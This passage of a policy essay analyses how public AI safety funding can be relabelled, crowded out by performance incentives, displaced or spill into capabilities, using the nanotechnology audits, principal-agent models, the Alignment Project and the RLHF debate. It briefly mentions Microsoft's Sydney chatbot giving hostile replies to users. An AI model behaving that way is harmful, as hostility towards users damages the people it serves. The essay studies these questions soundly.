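Maynard rejected 72 per cent of the reported money, while GAO's first audit rejected 18 per cent. The two reviews covered slightly different periods, but the gap remains when the periods are closer. In testimony to Congress, Maynard (2008) estimated that $13 million went to highly relevant research in 2006, less than half of what GAO had accepted for that fiscal year. He said the Initiative claimed five times his figure. That claim apparently drew on a wider list of projects than the one GAO audited, because the 2008 federal risk plan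 cited $68 million for the same year. David Rejeski, who directed the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, judged only 40 per cent of the projects in that plan highly relevant, according to *Federal nanotech risk research plan still comes up short* (2008).

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which studies count as safety research. A study can have risk as its main purpose and still not be specific enough to engineered nanomaterials to meet Maynard's test. Estimates of the share of safety money that went elsewhere depend on the test used, so they should be reported with it.

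### Why relabelling is cheaper than changing direction

The evidence about applicants is less direct than the audits of agencies, and the best of it is about how hard it is for scientists to change topic.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied targeted calls from NIH, the main American funder of medical research. Each call asks for proposals on a particular disease, method or population. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) explains that funders have long assumed scientists will adjust their work to suit these calls, but it was unclear whether they do, and at what price. Lecture slides on Policy Commons describe the data as 453 calls from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2–3 million.

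Myers measured how far each call lay from each scientist's existing work by comparing the wording of the scientist's earlier abstracts with the call's objectives, according to a summary by the American Council on Science and Health. He then modelled the decision to apply. In a model of this kind, a scientist weighs the money on offer and the chance of winning, which falls as more rivals enter, against the difficulty of moving to less familiar work. Because calls differ in both money and distance, data on who applied to which calls show how much extra money makes up for a given increase in distance.

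Getting scientists to change direction takes a lot of money. In Myers's working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), changing a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies a rise from about $330,000 to $1.33 million a year, for a change that Myers called qualitatively small. The published version of 2020 also describes the costs of switching as large, but suggests that targeted calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

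Myers did not study relabelling, but his result suggests why an applicant might prefer it. Suppose a laboratory plans three years of work on making AI agents better at long tasks. A government offers a grant of $1.2 million for research on detecting when agents deceive their users, and the call also mentions "reliable agents". The laboratory can rewrite its existing plan around reliability for $10,000 in staff time, with a 15 per cent chance of winning. Or it can switch to deception. It would then spend $60,000 on early experiments before applying and have a 25 per cent chance. If it won, it would also give up papers and software worth $700,000 to it. These numbers are invented. The expected gains are:

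Relabel: 0.15 × $1,200,000 − $10,000 = $170,000

Switch: 0.25 × ($1,200,000 − $700,000) − $60,000 = $65,000

The laboratory gains more by relabelling its existing research, even though reviewers prefer the real safety project. Offering a bigger grant is an expensive way to change this, because it also makes relabelling more rewarding. The grant would have to reach $2.25 million before switching to the safety project paid as well as relabelling. If stricter reviewing cut the relabelled proposal's chance of funding from 15 to 6 per cent, the proposal's expected value would be $62,000, and the laboratory would switch without a larger grant.

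A group that already studies deception does not have to switch topics and should usually beat both proposals. Relabelling is therefore most likely to succeed when a funding call offers more money than the existing specialists can use, which may well happen when a government enters a small field quickly.

*Nudging science in new directions*, from the American Economic Association, reports that scientists in Myers's data responded far more to calls close to their ongoing work. This is a reason to doubt that they could easily relabel anything, since distance from a call would then hardly have affected whether they applied. Honesty, or the expectation that reviewers would notice, may have held the others back. NIH's experience may still understate how easy relabelling is in AI, because it is hard to pass off research on one disease as research on another, whereas "robustness" and "reliability"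 are loose enough terms to fit a good deal of ordinary machine learning.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

The nanotechnology case shows that a government can overstate its safety research for years without anyone lying, and that an audit alone does not correct the practice. It also suggests looking first at agencies with broad scientific missions. NSF, which has the broadest mission of the agencies GAO reviewed, had by far the most projects that failed the first audit, while the Environmental Protection Agency had none. This is not evidence that NSF has misclassified any of its AI safety grants under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it awarded through a dedicated call rather than labelling as safety research afterwards.

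People can also confuse research on AI's risks with the use of AI against other risks. A model that finds weaknesses in computer networks may make a country safer, but building it is not research on whether AI systems are safe. Budget totals can obscure this difference. Most of techUK's "AI security" total is for biosecurity and cyber-defence, but someone who saw only the heading could easily think the money was spent on making AI safe.

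The 18 per cent failure rate cannot be used as an estimate for AI safety research. An auditor can usually tell a study of lung damage from a design for a water filter by reading the abstract. In AI, the same result often improves both safety and capability, so two careful auditors could disagree about many more projects than GAO and Maynard did. A project could also fail GAO's test without being the equivalent of capabilities research. For example, using nanotechnology to clean polluted soil need not advance the technology as a whole.

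GAO also judged each project's purpose from its abstract, its application and what the officials running it said. This can expose a project that is described honestly but labelled wrongly, such as a water filter listed under safety. It would probably miss the laboratory in the example above, because its application would give reliability as its primary purpose. To catch that, an auditor would have to compare the application with the laboratory's work before the funding call and after it received the money.

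## Why measurable performance crowds out safety work

A team can win a safety grant with an honest proposal and still drift towards capabilities research, because better performance is easier to show than lower risk. A new training method may raise a benchmark score within weeks. But if a deception monitor never flags anything, its developers still have to work out whether the model is honest or the monitor is broken.

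Economists have a standard model of this problem. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts, some harder to measure than others. One of their examples was paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

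### A team with two tasks

Suppose a research team divides its effort between safety, *s*, and performance, *c*. Each unit of effort earns it b_s if spent on safety and b_c if spent on performance. These rewards cover anything the team values, including papers, renewed grants, salaries and the interest of investors, and b_s also includes the satisfaction of doing safety work. The effort costs the team:

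½(s² + c² + 2k·s·c)

Because of the squares, each extra unit of effort on a task is harder than the last. The number *k* is how much harder work on one task makes work on the other, for example because both need the same engineers. For now, *k* lies between 0 and 1.

The team adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. One more unit costs s + k·c for safety and c + k·s for performance, so:

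b_s = s + k·c

b_c = c + k·s

Putting c = b_c − k·s into the first equation gives b_s − k·b_c = s(1 − k²). The same steps work for *c*, and the results are:

s = (b_s − k·b_c)/(1 − k²)

c = (b_c − k·b_s)/(1 − k²)

Safety effort falls to zero when k·b_c reaches b_s, and performance effort falls to zero when k·b_s reaches b_c. Past either point, the formula for that task gives negative effort, which is impossible, so the team works only on the other task, and its effort equals that task's reward. The table shows some cases with k = 0.5.

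| Reward for safety (b_s) | Reward for performance (b_c) | Safety effort (s) | Performance effort (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the first four rows, the reward for safety stays at 0.4. The grant is no smaller and safety work is no less satisfying, but the team does two-thirds less safety work when performance earns 0.6, and none when performance earns 0.8. To bring safety effort back to 0.4 while performance still earns 0.6, the funder has to raise the reward for safety by half.

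The result depends on *k* being positive. If work on performance makes safety work easier, perhaps because both use the same software, *k* is negative and a bigger reward for performance increases safety effort. With *k* = −0.5 and rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, *s* would be 0.93. People who say that safety and capabilities research help each other are in effect claiming that *k* is negative. Within one team over a year or two, *k* is probably positive because the team's working hours are fixed, but none of the studies discussed below measures it. If *k* = 1, effort on the two tasks is interchangeable and the team does only the one with the larger reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume *k* = 1 for much of their article.

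### The cost of a bigger reward for safety

Raising b_s to remedy this would make researchers bear more risk, because a funder can't observe effort and must reward results, which also depend on luck. Suppose two equally good teams search for deception in different models. One finds a clear case in its first month, while the other finds nothing because its model isn't deceptive. If a lot depends on results, the second team may lose its next grant through bad luck, and good researchers will avoid that risk unless someone compensates them for it.

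In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the compensation needed for the safety reward is:

½·r·b_s²·σ²

Here *r* is how much the team dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the luck in the measurement. The compensation grows with the square of the reward, so raising the reward from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies the compensation by 2.25. This increase costs more when the measurement is noisier. If the measure also rises with general capability, as many safety benchmarks do, part of the bigger reward will still go to performance work.

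The funder could instead reduce the reward for performance. If b_c falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while b_s stays at 0.4, safety effort returns to 0.4 and the team bears no extra risk. Performance effort drops to zero, which might matter to a university but not to a funder that only wants safety.

Even a funder that puts some value on performance may do best to discourage it. Let V_s and V_c be the funder's value for a unit of effort on each task, and suppose it can't measure safety at all. Adapted to the cost function above, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward the funder can add for performance is:

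(V_c − k·V_s)/(1 + r·σ_c²·(1 − k²))

σ_c² is the noise in measuring performance. If the funder values safety effort at 1 and performance effort at 0.4, and *k* is 0.5, the top line is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The best reward is therefore slightly negative, although performance is worth something to the funder. The formula holds as long as other rewards keep the team working on both tasks.

When only part of a job can be measured, it is sometimes best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who wants a builder to finish on time and pay attention to detail, but can measure only the first. If the builder can freely shift effort between the two, any bonus for punctuality will draw all of it away from the details, so a fixed fee works better. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the client asks. Similarly, a safety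 funder could pay steady salaries to researchers who already care about the problem, but this would fail with researchers who don't.

A funder can weaken only the rewards it controls. An employer can forbid staff to do other work, which the theory suggests is most useful when the main job is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies in which electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff when individual sales were hard to measure. The firms could stop these employees from selling rivals' products. A government agency has much less power over a university laboratory, whose members also need to please conference reviewers and future employers.

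### What publication rewards

The best evidence that machine learning rewards performance comes from its papers. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri et al., 2021) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. The researchers read more than 3,500 sentences and noted every quality presented as desirable. Performance was among these qualities in 96 of the papers, and novelty in 77. Only two papers mentioned possible negative effects of the work, and 68 mentioned no societal need.

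Researchers need acceptances at these conferences to advance their careers, and Birhane and colleagues point out that researchers write papers to win over reviewers. The papers are therefore a reasonable guide to what researchers think reviewers want. They are a weaker guide to what reviewers reward, because the sample has no rejected papers. The 96 per cent figure also doesn't show that safety papers are at a disadvantage, because researchers writing about a deception monitor would promote its performance too, meaning the share of deceptions it catches.

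The sample is also old and small. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that used word lists to classify 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Performance, novelty and generalizability stood out in AI fields such as computer vision. Abstracts on human-computer interaction and the ethics of computing mentioned novelty and efficiency less often.

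In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), all three interviewees who worked on language processing said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best current models. One said that reviewers sometimes asked why a study had not used larger models, which academic budgets could not cover. Researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Privacy researchers can often prove mathematically how much information a method leaks, and their field judges work by these guarantees. Three interviews can't show what a whole field is like, but the privacy case suggests that a protective property can compete with performance for researchers' attention if it can be measured convincingly.

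*Position* (2026), an opinion paper, argues that rewarding researchers for beating the best published score favours work that uses a lot of data and computing power, and that reviewers often mistake a system's size and complexity for depth. If that is right, a simple experiment on why a model misbehaves would be at a disadvantage, even if it taught people more about safety than a higher score would.

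Publication figures also provide the best evidence against crowding out. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of where research on safety and on racial harm appears, counted 34 AI safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the papers accepted at the conferences it covered. It counted 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent, and 97.1 per cent of the safety papers appeared at mainstream conferences rather than specialised ethics ones. This growth shows that the publication system does not simply shut out safety work.

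But in the multitask model, safety effort can still grow when both rewards rise, as long as b_s rises by more than *k* times the rise in b_c. More grants, more jobs and greater public concern have probably raised b_s since 2020. The model predicts only that there would have been more safety work if performance had been rewarded less, and a count of papers can't test that. The count also doesn't show how many of the 1,282 papers made differential progress.

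Careless reviewing could make the problem worse. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors who choose between exploratory research and research designed to get accepted, and reviewers who choose between careful assessment and a quick check for superficial signs of quality. In an example with invented numbers, designing work for acceptance is worth 0.2 less to authors than exploring when every review is careful, and 0.3 more when every review is superficial. Authors then do better by designing for acceptance once more than 40 per cent of reviews are superficial. If easy-to-write papers also add to reviewers' workload, quick reviews might, in the same example, become the better choice for reviewers once 60 per cent of authors write such papers.

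When the shares of superficial research and superficial reviewing are both above their thresholds, each encourages the other, and the community settles into both. Below both thresholds, careful reviewing and exploratory research support each other. Liu and colleagues mention that the ICLR machine learning conference had 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews in 2026, so reviewers may well have a heavy workload. But the model is purely theoretical and concerns exploratory research in general, so it applies to safety only where safety work is the slower and less certain option.

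### Reviewers, programme managers and renewal

Grant reviewers judge a plan before seeing results, so they might prefer familiar work with a clear measure of success. An experiment at an American medical school supports part of this. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 142 researchers to judge 150 short proposals about endocrine disease, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's identities. Scores rose with novelty at first, but highly novel proposals scored lower.

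Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average. They also found that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, apparently because they noticed more faults. A panel of capabilities researchers might therefore mark down capabilities proposals for flaws it would miss in safety proposals, which complicates the usual worry about AI panels.

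The European Research Council, which funds basic research, may have a similar problem with novelty. Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim* reported an analysis of the council's early grants in which applicants with a record of highly novel research were less likely to win funding. Reinhilde Veugelers, who co-wrote the analysis, had sat on the council's scientific board. The analysis also described panels so overloaded with proposals that they took shortcuts.

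Neither study compares safety proposals with capabilities proposals, so the evidence that grant review crowds out safety work is only indirect. The argument also depends on safety proposals being newer or harder to judge than the proposals they compete with, though safety work can be routine and capabilities work highly novel.

There is much more data on renewals, though it again comes from medicine. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 funding cycles of NIH's main research grant between 1980 and 2015. It measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, after allowing for differences between researchers, institutions and grants.

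| Sign of a risky grant | Fall in renewal rate, percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Results at the extremes, either breakthroughs or failures | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Work that disrupts existing knowledge | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| A move away from the researcher's earlier work | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| A topic unlike what others in the field study | 4.0 | 9.5% |

The third row is the most relevant to a field that needs to recruit. A machine learning researcher who takes up safety moves away from their earlier work, and at NIH such moves were associated with fewer grant renewals. Azoulay and Greenblatt report that the penalty was larger for new investigators, and a young field may have many of them.

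Some penalty may be justified, since riskier projects fail more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that it is too large, partly because the risky grants that did win renewal produced papers that patents cited more often. Their data are observational, so something else about risky grants could explain their lower renewal rates. Novel work, unlike risky work, had higher renewal rates, so it is hard to claim that panels dislike anything new. Renewal panels may differ from the medical-school reviewers because they can look at what a novel project has already produced, while those reviewers saw only ideas.

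How much applicants respond to such pressure is less certain. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, an emergency research fund, in which 78 per cent said they would change their research significantly if they were free of funders' demands. Some said they would choose more ambitious programmes or new topics. These answers are stated intentions, and the survey was not about safety.

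Programme managers need results for a different reason, which is to justify their next budget. Suppose a manager must request that budget after 18 months, when one project can report a higher benchmark score and another is still collecting examples for its deception monitor. The first project helps the manager's case more. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that officials who answer to politicians may want to show steady success with few failures, but they did not test this explanation. There is no direct evidence of this in AI programmes.

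### When safety work produces the striking result

There is no direct evidence about ministers either. They may well like to announce visible achievements, but they can announce a safety budget the day they approve it, as the British Chancellor did for the AI Security Institute. The pressure on safety work would come later, when a minister wants something to show for the money. It would then matter whether safety researchers had anything the public could understand.

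Testing institutes often produce measurable safety results. Transformer reported in 2026 that the AI Security Institute routinely found vulnerabilities that other government agencies had overlooked. OpenAI and Anthropic each listed several of its findings in the documents they published with new models. A vulnerability is fairly easy to verify, since anyone with access to the model can repeat the attack. In the multitask model of incentives, this kind of work can be strongly rewarded without much noise, so it can compete with work on performance.

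The American experience has been less encouraging. The same company documents listed no vulnerabilities found by CAISI, which has about a sixth of the British institute's funding and less than a third of its staff. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The centre could keep testing, but its staff no longer got public credit for their findings. Researchers' reward for safety work therefore depends partly on whether governments let them publish it.

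A strong reward for finding weaknesses can also draw effort away from fixing them. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) counts 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences among the work cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. Zhang argues that an attack is publishable if it breaks one model once, while reviewers expect a defence to survive many kinds of attack on many models without making those models less useful. A defence may look like a success until somebody breaks it a year later. In terms of the multitask model, both tasks are safety work, but attacks are easier to measure.

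The gap is modest and could reflect the topics of the 16 reviews, since the most lopsided each covered a particular type of attack. The counts also leave out rejected papers, so they can't show that peer reviewers caused the imbalance. But the imbalance varied considerably between research communities. In this sample, computer-security conferences published about twice as many attack papers as defence papers, while NeurIPS and ICML, the two machine learning conferences that Birhane and colleagues studied, published slightly more defence papers.

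## How the market draws in people, projects and results

Companies can affect publicly funded safety research without applying for a grant. They can hire the researchers, share the cost of the projects and build the results into products. A company that receives public money for safety can cut its own safety budget and spend the savings elsewhere.

### Hiring

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that the government struggles to recruit experts to test and evaluate AI models because they could easily earn more at companies. According to FedScoop, he wanted to bring talented people into CAISI for temporary "tours of duty". He was arguing for a bigger budget, and the report of his testimony includes no pay figures. His testimony is good evidence that a senior official sees pay as an obstacle, but not of how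 large the pay gap is.

The figures for universities are better, though older. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. These figures cover all of AI and predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about safety researchers today.

A researcher who moves to a company may still work on safety, since many companies have safety teams that can study the newest models from the inside. The move isn't capture either, because the grant paid for safety work until the researcher left. But competition for staff reduces how much work a grant can fund. Suppose a £450,000 grant supports a team building a deception monitor, and each researcher costs £90,000 a year (the salaries here are invented). The grant pays for five years of one researcher's time,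 but if rival offers push the annual cost to £150,000, it pays for only three. The students on the team may also prefer work that will impress a future employer. In the multitask model from the previous section, this raises the reward for performance even though the grant hasn't changed.

Short grants make it harder to compete with a company that offers a permanent job. Britain's Alignment Project recommended that projects last six to 24 months, but those funded directly by the AI Security Institute were supposed to last only four to six months, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). In the same document, applicants asked how they could hire anyone when projects were due to start within two weeks of a signed agreement. The institute replied that they could build recruitment time into their plans. Researchers can't count on a second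 grant either. When the institute announced the first awards, it expected to open another round that summer, but on the programme's page, *The Alignment Project*, it describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely and promises only further academic grants.

People also move into government. According to that page, the institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both companies. The page is partly a recruitment advertisement and gives no figure for departures, so it can't show whether the institute gains more people from companies than it loses to them. It suggests that some senior researchers will accept a government job if it comes with interesting work, computing power and early access to models.

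### Who chooses the Alignment Project's grants

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with about £15 million and grew to £27 million. Its funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, alongside public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia and several private donors. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101, and the project funded 60, which works out at about £450,000 each.

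Companies that sell AI therefore help pay for research on whether AI is safe. This doesn't show that they influenced the choice of projects, and the published rules are the best place to look for evidence on that.

Research sponsors, who were staff of the UK AI Security Institute, judged the initial proposals on five criteria and helped shortlisted applicants improve them. A separate panel then assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. The institute kept sponsors off the panel so that they could not argue for projects they had helped to write, and it took conflicts of interest into account from the first review. But the institute's *How to apply* allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". This gave the funders a formal way to influence the results. The rules do not specify what criteria they could use or how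 much their scores would count.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant does not affect the existing selection process and only pays for more projects that reviewers have already vetted. The timing makes this plausible, because applications closed in September 2025 and the institute announced OpenAI as a new partner at the same time as the winners. Anthropic and AWS had joined before applications opened, so the timing doesn't show whether they influenced the selection. There is no public evidence that either company changed a decision.

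One funder, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, announced that Canada's contribution of up to $1 million was specifically for Canadian research. That restriction favours a country rather than a type of research, but it shows that a member of the coalition could direct its own money.

A funder looking for quick commercial returns would probably have chosen different projects from the ones that won. One group, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, is studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and what happens if designers deliberately make it forget things. Other projects draw on mathematics, learning theory and cognitive science. A company may eventually find a use for such work.

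The other support is more clearly tied to the market. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised up to £5 million in computing credits from AWS, as well as venture capital to "accelerate commercial alignment solutions". Companies that applied could receive investment in exchange for equity, while universities and non-profits would normally get grants. The UK government's *The Alignment Project*, the original call, warned commercial applicants that the funding partners could impose extra terms. Publication rules could also depend on the funder.

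Suppose a start-up builds a tool that detects when a coding agent ignores its instructions. Customers like the tool, but they would pay more for an agent that makes fewer mistakes. An investor who owns part of the start-up will want it to build that agent. This becomes capture if staff paid by a public safety grant move to the new product. It isn't capture if only the investor's money pays for the change, because no government granted that money for safety.

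The government's own criteria can also pull projects towards the market. Under "actionability", applicants had to consider how their research met the needs of industry or regulators for developing and deploying AI safely. This requirement is sensible, since a safety method has to be used to protect anyone. But companies are most eager to use methods that also improve their products, so a reviewer who gives a lot of weight to industry's needs may favour those methods.

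### From a safety experiment to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example of spillover, the use of a safety result to improve capabilities. In RLHF, developers train a system to behave in ways that people rate highly.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the method work on much more complex tasks than before. They started from the difficulty of writing down what we want a machine to do. A robot that learns by trial and error needs a formula that rewards good behaviour, but it is hard to write one for scrambling an egg, and a robot that follows a bad formula may do something nobody wanted. They connected this problem with worries about AI systems whose goals differ from ours. They expected the method to make AI more useful as well as safer, writing that solving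 the problem would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

The system in training first tries out a task, and people watch pairs of short video clips and choose the better one in each pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The system then practises the task to earn as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new clips for people to compare. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards predicted for clips A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

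P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

With predicted rewards of R_A = 3 and R_B = 2, the reward model gives a 73 per cent probability that the person picks A. Its error is −ln of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The error is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Training reduces the average error, so surprising choices change the predicted rewards the most.

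A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the system did. Academic researchers had already tried the basic approach on simpler tasks, and Christiano and colleagues presented scaling it up as their advance.

Irving later started a larger team at OpenAI to apply the method to language models. The commercial value became clear with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When InstructGPT was the same size as GPT-3, people preferred its answers 85 per cent of the time.

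OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) credited this success to techniques from the company's alignment research and announced that InstructGPT was now the default model for its paying developers. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

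Companies did this work, so it isn't an example of captured government funding, but it shows how a publicly funded result could spread. On academic tests, OpenAI claimed only that the training had not made GPT-3 worse. The training mostly made GPT-3 more useful, and it probably affected capabilities mainly through the investment that a popular product attracted.

#### Christiano and his critics

Christiano defended the work in a 2023 forum post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until they had tried the basic solution. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might go wrong. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also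 need a reward learned from people.

He thought safety research had sped up capabilities progress only slightly, because few people worked on safety, they weren't trying to speed up AI, and companies would have found RLHF or something similar anyway. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have left people unaware of how capable AI already was, and that progress would have been more abrupt once they found out. He made a "wild" guess that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some early work on training language models, had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

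A commenter whom Christiano calls Oliver thought the harm was much greater. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, partly because it started a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. He pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-3 long before ChatGPT, and that between the two releases the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to build its own RLHF system was Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. He took this as evidence that other companies would not have built one soon.

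Christiano replied that other things mattered much more than RLHF: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy for many people to try, and the public had not realised how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. He and Oliver came closer to agreeing as the discussion in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* went on, and both accepted that $10 billion was plausible if total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Oliver estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go to more dangerous research than most AI investment does.

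Both numbers are guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. If half of that effect came from RLHF, Oliver's estimate implies that RLHF brought advanced AI forward by four to eight weeks.

Some evidence emerged soon afterwards, when Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that became notorious for hostile replies. Oliver cited another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and argued that the result was too unreliable to sell. If both were right, the lack of RLHF made the product unviable. Commenters also compared two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, but these may have differed in other ways.

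Another critic argued that the safety researchers achieved nothing by developing RLHF first if companies would have developed it anyway, and caused the harm if companies wouldn't have. Christiano answered that developing something earlier still matters, because other safety work can build on it sooner. He added that a project with a harmful side effect can still be good overall if its benefits are larger.

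This reply deals with the dilemma, but it requires a comparison for which nobody has reliable numbers. Christiano's view of future research is more useful to a funder. He didn't think work on RLHF automatically counted as alignment, and he wanted each project to show that it addressed an important failure. A proposal to train models to answer correctly when people can't easily check the answers would meet that standard, but a proposal to collect human feedback more cheaply would need a further argument.

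### Grants that replace a company's own spending

Suppose a government gives a company £10 million for safety research, and the company then drops its plan to spend £4 million of its own money on the same work. Safety research grows by only £6 million, and the company has £4 million left over, which it might spend on training a more capable model. This is displacement, and it doesn't meet the test for capture because an auditor would find that every pound of the grant had gone to safety.

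The grant could also lead the company to spend more of its own money on safety. If the grant pays for equipment that makes further experiments worthwhile, the company might add £2 million to its planned safety budget, and spending on safety research would grow by £12 million.

Displacement is hard to prevent by contract because it depends on what the company would have done without the grant. The Alignment Project's standard grant agreement, from the British science department DSIT, forbids recipients from using the grant to subsidise their other economic or research activities. Under the agreement, funding from elsewhere for the same purpose counts as duplicate funding if the recipient does not declare it. Neither provision requires a company to keep up the safety spending it had planned before it applied.

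Companies also fund the Alignment Project, so displacement could happen inside a donor. OpenAI could in principle count its £5.6 million as part of its safety effort and spend less on its own alignment team. There is no evidence that it did. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at the company, told reporters that the contribution "complements our internal alignment work", according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. OpenAI says its own staff do research that needs its most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outside researchers explore ideas that may not fit the company's plans. If it keeps to this division, there should be little displacement, because OpenAI wouldn't have done the outside work itself.

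Economists have studied displacement in other kinds of research for decades, with mixed results. David, Hall and Toole (2000), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 33 sets of findings, of which 11 suggested that public money replaced private spending. These included nine of the 19 findings on individual firms or smaller units, but only two of the 14 on whole industries or countries. One possible reason is that a subsidised firm cuts its own budget while other firms learn from its research and increase theirs. Another is that governments often support industries that are growing anyway, which makes the subsidies look more effective than they are.

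In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen addressed the second problem by using changes in military research budgets, which governments often raise because of wars or threats rather than because an industry is doing well. Using data on industries in rich countries and on French firms, they found that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led to a rise of about 5 to 6 per cent in privately funded research. In an industry with £10 million of public and £40 million of private research, an extra £1 million from the government would bring in about £2 million more from firms.

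This is encouraging for research funding in general, but less so for safety. The study covers all of a firm's research, so the extra private money may not go to the purpose the government chose. A company that uses a safety grant to build better testing tools may then spend more on the products it can now test. An economist would count that spending as a success for the subsidy, even though it may advance capabilities more than safety. The 40 per cent displacement in the example above is only an illustration, because neither study supports a particular figure for AI safety grants.

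### When better safety methods lead to more risk

Even if a grant displaces nothing and produces a method that works, developers may respond by taking more risks, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Competition can strengthen this response, because a developer that uses a safety improvement to move faster may overtake one that uses it to be more careful.

A small invented model shows how. Two developers compete for a prize worth 1. Each can gain extra performance, *x*, by skipping safety checks. If its system wins, the chance of a disaster is x/a, where *a* stands for the quality of safety methods. Better methods raise *a*, so the same shortcuts become less dangerous. The winner gets the prize unless there is a disaster. If the rival's extra performance is *y* and the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two, a developer's expected gain is:

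(½ + x − y)(1 − x/a)

A little more performance raises the chance of winning, which is worth having only if no disaster follows, so the benefit is 1 − x/a. It also raises the chance of disaster by 1/a per unit, which matters only if the developer wins, so the cost is (½ + x − y)/a. Each developer keeps adding performance until the two are equal. Since the developers are identical, x = y, and for any *a* above ½:

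1 − x/a = 1/(2a), so x = a − ½

The risk of disaster, x/a, is then 1 − 1/(2a), which rises as safety methods improve.

The result depends on how competition works. If the chance of winning depends instead on the ratio of performances, as x/(x + y), the same steps give x = a/3, and the risk is one in three no matter how good the safety methods are. The table compares the two cases.

| Quality of safety methods (a) | Extra performance if the gap decides | Risk if the gap decides | Extra performance if the ratio decides | Risk if the ratio decides |
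|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 17% | 0.20 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 33% | 0.25 | 33% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.33 | 33% |

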